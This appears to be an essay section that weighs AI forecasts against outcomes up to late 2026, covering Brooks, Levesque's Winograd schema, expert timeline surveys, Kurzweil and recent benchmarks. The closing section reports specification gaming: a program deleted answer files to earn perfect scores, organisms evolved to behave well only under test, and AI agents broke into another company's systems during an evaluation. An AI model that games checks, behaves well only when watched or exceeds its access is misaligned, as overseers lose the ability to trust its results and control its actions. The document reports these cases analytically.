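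Brooks's record is mainly evidence about machines in the physical world, and he warns against confusing the speed of research with the speed at which technology spreads through an economy. AI could progress very fast at work that needs only a computer even while robots can't climb a step in a cluttered house. Such work includes writing software and much of AI research, on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. Brooks's 2018 list has no entry for AI research. Its closest entries are for machines with a continuing inner life: an AI "at the level of a mouse" no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. A machine could be very good at research, and dangerous, without resembling either animal.

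A slow timeline does not by itself make preparation pointless. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond to the argument that advanced AI is far off by saying that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI that needs them. Brooks's scores can't be used to rebut this, because they measure only how fast the technology arrives.

### Levesque on the method

Levesque spent his career on the older approach to AI, in which programmers represent knowledge in symbols and the machine reasons with them. In a review of *Machines Like Us*, Levesque's book with Ronald Brachman, Kautz (2023) writes that this approach dominated the field until 2012, when a neural network easily won an object-recognition contest.

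In his 2017 book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, Levesque distinguished real intelligence, in which a machine behaves sensibly by applying what it knows, from faked intelligence, in which it gives the same impression by other means. He thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, rewards faking. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman had been hailed as a winner, though almost nobody would call it intelligent.

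Levesque had proposed a replacement in 2010, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In Levesque's best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammatical structure, so to tell what "it" refers to, a reader has to know that an object fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

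The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random. A simple trick, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. The designers also rejected sentences that word associations give away, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. People score around 95%.

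Machines did badly for years. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) gives the best score in 2018 on the main collection of 273 sentences as 63%. Researchers then took language models already trained to predict words in huge amounts of text and trained them further on similar pronoun problems. The score rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and to 90.1% in November. Such a model needs no explicit rule about containers. One can replace the pronoun with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the version the model gives the higher probability.

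Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped Levesque design the Winograd Schema Challenge, do not accept machines' success on it as evidence of common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which they co-wrote, grants that machines have largely overcome the challenge as originally formulated. They concede that they were wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to pass. They judge that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate measure of common-sense reasoning.

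Levesque did not co-write that paper and may not share its conclusion. *Machines Like Us* came out in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. Its subtitle, "Toward AI with Common Sense", implies that AI did not yet have common sense.

Other researchers had warned the designers before any machine came close, so accusing the designers of moving the goalposts seems unfair. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis in an email that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Another colleague predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

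Kocijan and colleagues also report flaws in the test. Simple associations give away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the reader must decide which needs to be "repaired", a word associated with roofs rather than trees. This flaw can't explain much of the final score, because a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would average about 57%, far below 90%. A more serious problem is that the models' training text may have contained the sentences or the knowledge behind them. When other researchers corrected for this and for loose scoring, performance fell significantly. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

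So success on the test did not prove common sense, and *WinoWhat* (2025) still found no proof that solving it requires any. This doesn't show that language models lack common sense either. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) objected that the winning systems had not shown they could do other language tasks, but today's general-purpose chatbots have. Kocijan and colleagues note that the experiments that corrected for leaks and loose scoring covered only models specially trained on labelled examples, not the later models that learned without them.

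The best reply to the sceptics is that chatbots now do every day what Kocijan and colleagues themselves suggested as harder tests. They read long documents and answer open questions about them, and they carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions. They make mistakes, some of them odd, but anyone who calls all of this faking has to say what a machine could do that wouldn't count as faking. Levesque's distinction does identify a real weakness, since a system that relies on patterns in its training data may fail without warning when a situation is unlike anything in that data.

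That weakness does not guarantee safety. If an AI could help someone design a biological weapon, the weapon would be just as dangerous whether the AI understood biology or only imitated people who do.

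## How did the forecasts of 2018 compare with what happened?

Brooks was unusual in putting dates on his predictions and scoring them. The best record of what AI researchers in general expected is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a survey from May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied.

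### The expert surveys

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than most definitions of AGI, since a machine that did every task better than people but cost more would not count. Müller and Bostrom had used a looser definition in a survey of 2012 and 2013, which they posted online in 2025 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They had asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

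Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2025, nine years after the survey, and 50% in 2061, 45 years after it. Respondents disagreed widely. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the machines in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put an almost identical question to a wider range of specialists, and the median answers were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

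The wording of the question mattered even more than the respondents' region. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their average estimate of the probability reached 50% only in 2138, 122 years after the survey. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues have found the same gap in every later round and cannot fully explain it. People may become more cautious when they have just thought about particular jobs, such as surgery.

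Respondents give different answers even when two questions are logically equivalent. Half of them estimate the year when the probability will reach a given level, and the other half estimate the probability for a given year. In 2023, answers to the first question put a 50% chance 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. A difference of ten or twenty years between two surveys therefore means little unless the wording was the same.

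The wording stayed the same in the two later rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third round, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023.

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

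The forecast date for machines to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the next year, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found little change before then. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2060. A group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, but that shift was small enough to be chance.

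The 2023 jump was smaller for specific tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of them in both 2022 and 2023, and the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of when it could do particular tasks.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a more recent median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, a definition that excludes physical work. The median is for people who had entered an open forecasting survey the year before. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI describes them as junior AI professionals whose outlook is common among people who work on AI safety, though it acknowledges that this is an oversimplification. The gap between 2047 and 2030 is therefore partly due to differences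 in who was surveyed and what they were asked.

### Five milestones

The 2016 respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and enough time has passed to check some of those predictions. The forecast years below are those by which the average respondent gave AI a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast | Achieved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2025 | At least 3 years too early |
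| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | 5 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 | 33 years too late |

Some of the achievement dates are matters of judgement. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020. GPT-4 got the top mark in an American school-leaving history exam, which includes essays, in March 2023. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Companies showed robots folding clothes in 2024 and 2025, but the robots were much slower than a shop worker.

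The last milestone also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, whereas most of the famous results of 2026 answer questions that people had posed. There is little doubt that the other requirement, proving the theorems, has been met. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company counts 63% of these as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. They judge at least three of the results to be worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The model failed at most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, but a typical result took only about three hours of ordinary computing.

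On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results but had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually have one.

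Researchers had hardly expected this even in 2023, when GPT-4 was already in use. In that year's survey, they predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected AI to get so good so quickly at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

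One milestone reached before its 50% date proves little, since about half should be reached early. An error of 33 years is harder to excuse, and respondents erred in both directions, too hopeful about laundry and far too cautious about mathematics. They expected machines to be able to drive trucks within 10 to 13 years, depending on the region, but to take over AI research only after 80 to 124 years. Respondents in 2023, asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, most often named computing and mathematical ones. They apparently assumed that work they found hard would also be hard for machines.

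A likely reason for the error is that a computer can check a proof. In training, a model can try thousands of arguments and learn from whether each one is correct, but there is no equally clear test for whether a pile of shirts is tidy. If so, progress should be fastest where results are easy to check, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence about the rest of human work than the respondents of 2016 would have supposed. They expected machines to do top-level mathematical research in 43 years and everything in 45.

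### Kurzweil's dates and AI in late 2026

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who has worked at Google since 2012, was far more optimistic than the average researcher. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He also predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when people would merge with machines and human intelligence would grow enormously. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2018 his date for human-level AI was 32 years earlier than the researchers' date for machines that can do every task. The researchers' date has since moved 14 years closer to his.

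Kurzweil's first date is three years away, and whether he is right will depend on which test is used. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges talk to the machine for two hours each. Passing it would settle the bet, but it wouldn't show that a machine can do everything a person can.

AGI may be close by looser definitions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is "almost" there. But he notes that his definition excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks.

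The research group Epoch AI has measured that gap by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading it by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings.

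Hong and colleagues give some reasons why benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, make models look better than this. Benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Both reasons fit the contrast with mathematics. But Epoch is a small organisation that does unusual research, and its tasks do not represent the whole economy.

AI also still fails at things that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors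 in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, so the scores overstate how often AI fails at simple things in general. The scores still matter for the 2016 definition, because a machine that miscounts mugs one time in twenty is not better than people at every task, even if it can prove theorems about prime numbers.

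The main forecasts of 2016 can't be judged yet. The average researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do everything by 2025. They can't, which is the outcome the forecast treated as 90% likely. The average researcher's 50% date was 2061, which is 35 years away. Nobody can know before then whether that date was too early, but such machines could arrive much sooner and show that it was too late. The record on mathematics is a reason to suspect they will. The respondents' dates for truck driving (2027), best-selling novels (2049) and surgery (2053) are still in the future, as is Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

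### How AI systems behave when they are able

These dates concern only what AI can do. The argument for danger also depends on what AI does with its abilities, and some evidence about that already existed when Friend's article came out. In March 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al.) collected 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 that researchers had sent in, about computer programs that surprised the people who ran them. Many are cases of specification gaming, which Lehman and colleagues compare to stories in which a genie grants a wish literally but not as anyone intended.

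Digital evolution works much like animal breeding. The computer makes many copies of a program with small random changes, scores each copy by a formula meant to express what the researcher wants, and breeds from the ones that score best. After many generations the programs score very well, but they may not do what the researcher wanted.

In one case, researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software. They scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which they kept in files on the same computer. After some generations, several candidates got perfect scores although the programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files. With nothing to compare, the scoring program found no errors and gave every candidate full marks.

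In the other case, Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms at Michigan State University, wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved not to reproduce when they received them. After he changed the inputs to match normal conditions, organisms evolved that used their faster methods of reproducing only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He eventually had to track reproduction in the main population instead.

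These programs had no understanding of a test or of anyone running it, and selection kept whichever ones passed. The cases are therefore good evidence for one part of Bostrom's argument, that a system can pursue something other than what its makers wanted without malice or any human-like drive. Ofria's organisms are also a primitive version of the treacherous turn, because they show that removing everything that behaves badly in a test can leave things that behave well only in the test.

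The anecdotes can't show how common such behaviour is, because Lehman and colleagues picked them for being surprising. In both cases the researchers noticed the problem, and Ofria fixed his, which fits Pinker's view that engineers learn from failures. But such a collection can include only exploits that somebody noticed.

In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI, published an investigation of the most serious recent case, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. They seemed to do this mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The agents could understand their instructions, so the case weakens Pinker's reply to the paper-clip story. It also fits Bostrom's claim about instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access they had not been given, as a way to reach a narrow goal.

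There is still a large gap between this behavior and human extinction. A system that games a test acts as if it wants a good score, and may have no further use for power once it has one. Bostrom's argument also requires an AI that pursues a goal without limit and has a decisive lead over everyone else. Specification gaming makes unintended aims more likely, and the 2026 case suggests that capable agents may cross boundaries in pursuing them, but both provide little evidence about whether an AI could defeat all resistance.

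AI researchers have long taken the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously without treating it as likely. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" result such as human extinction. They also showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell for why advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it raised at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on that problem then was less valuable than other work in the field.

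In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Such estimates are even harder to score than the dates, because human survival to 2061 would be consistent with a 5% risk or a much higher one.
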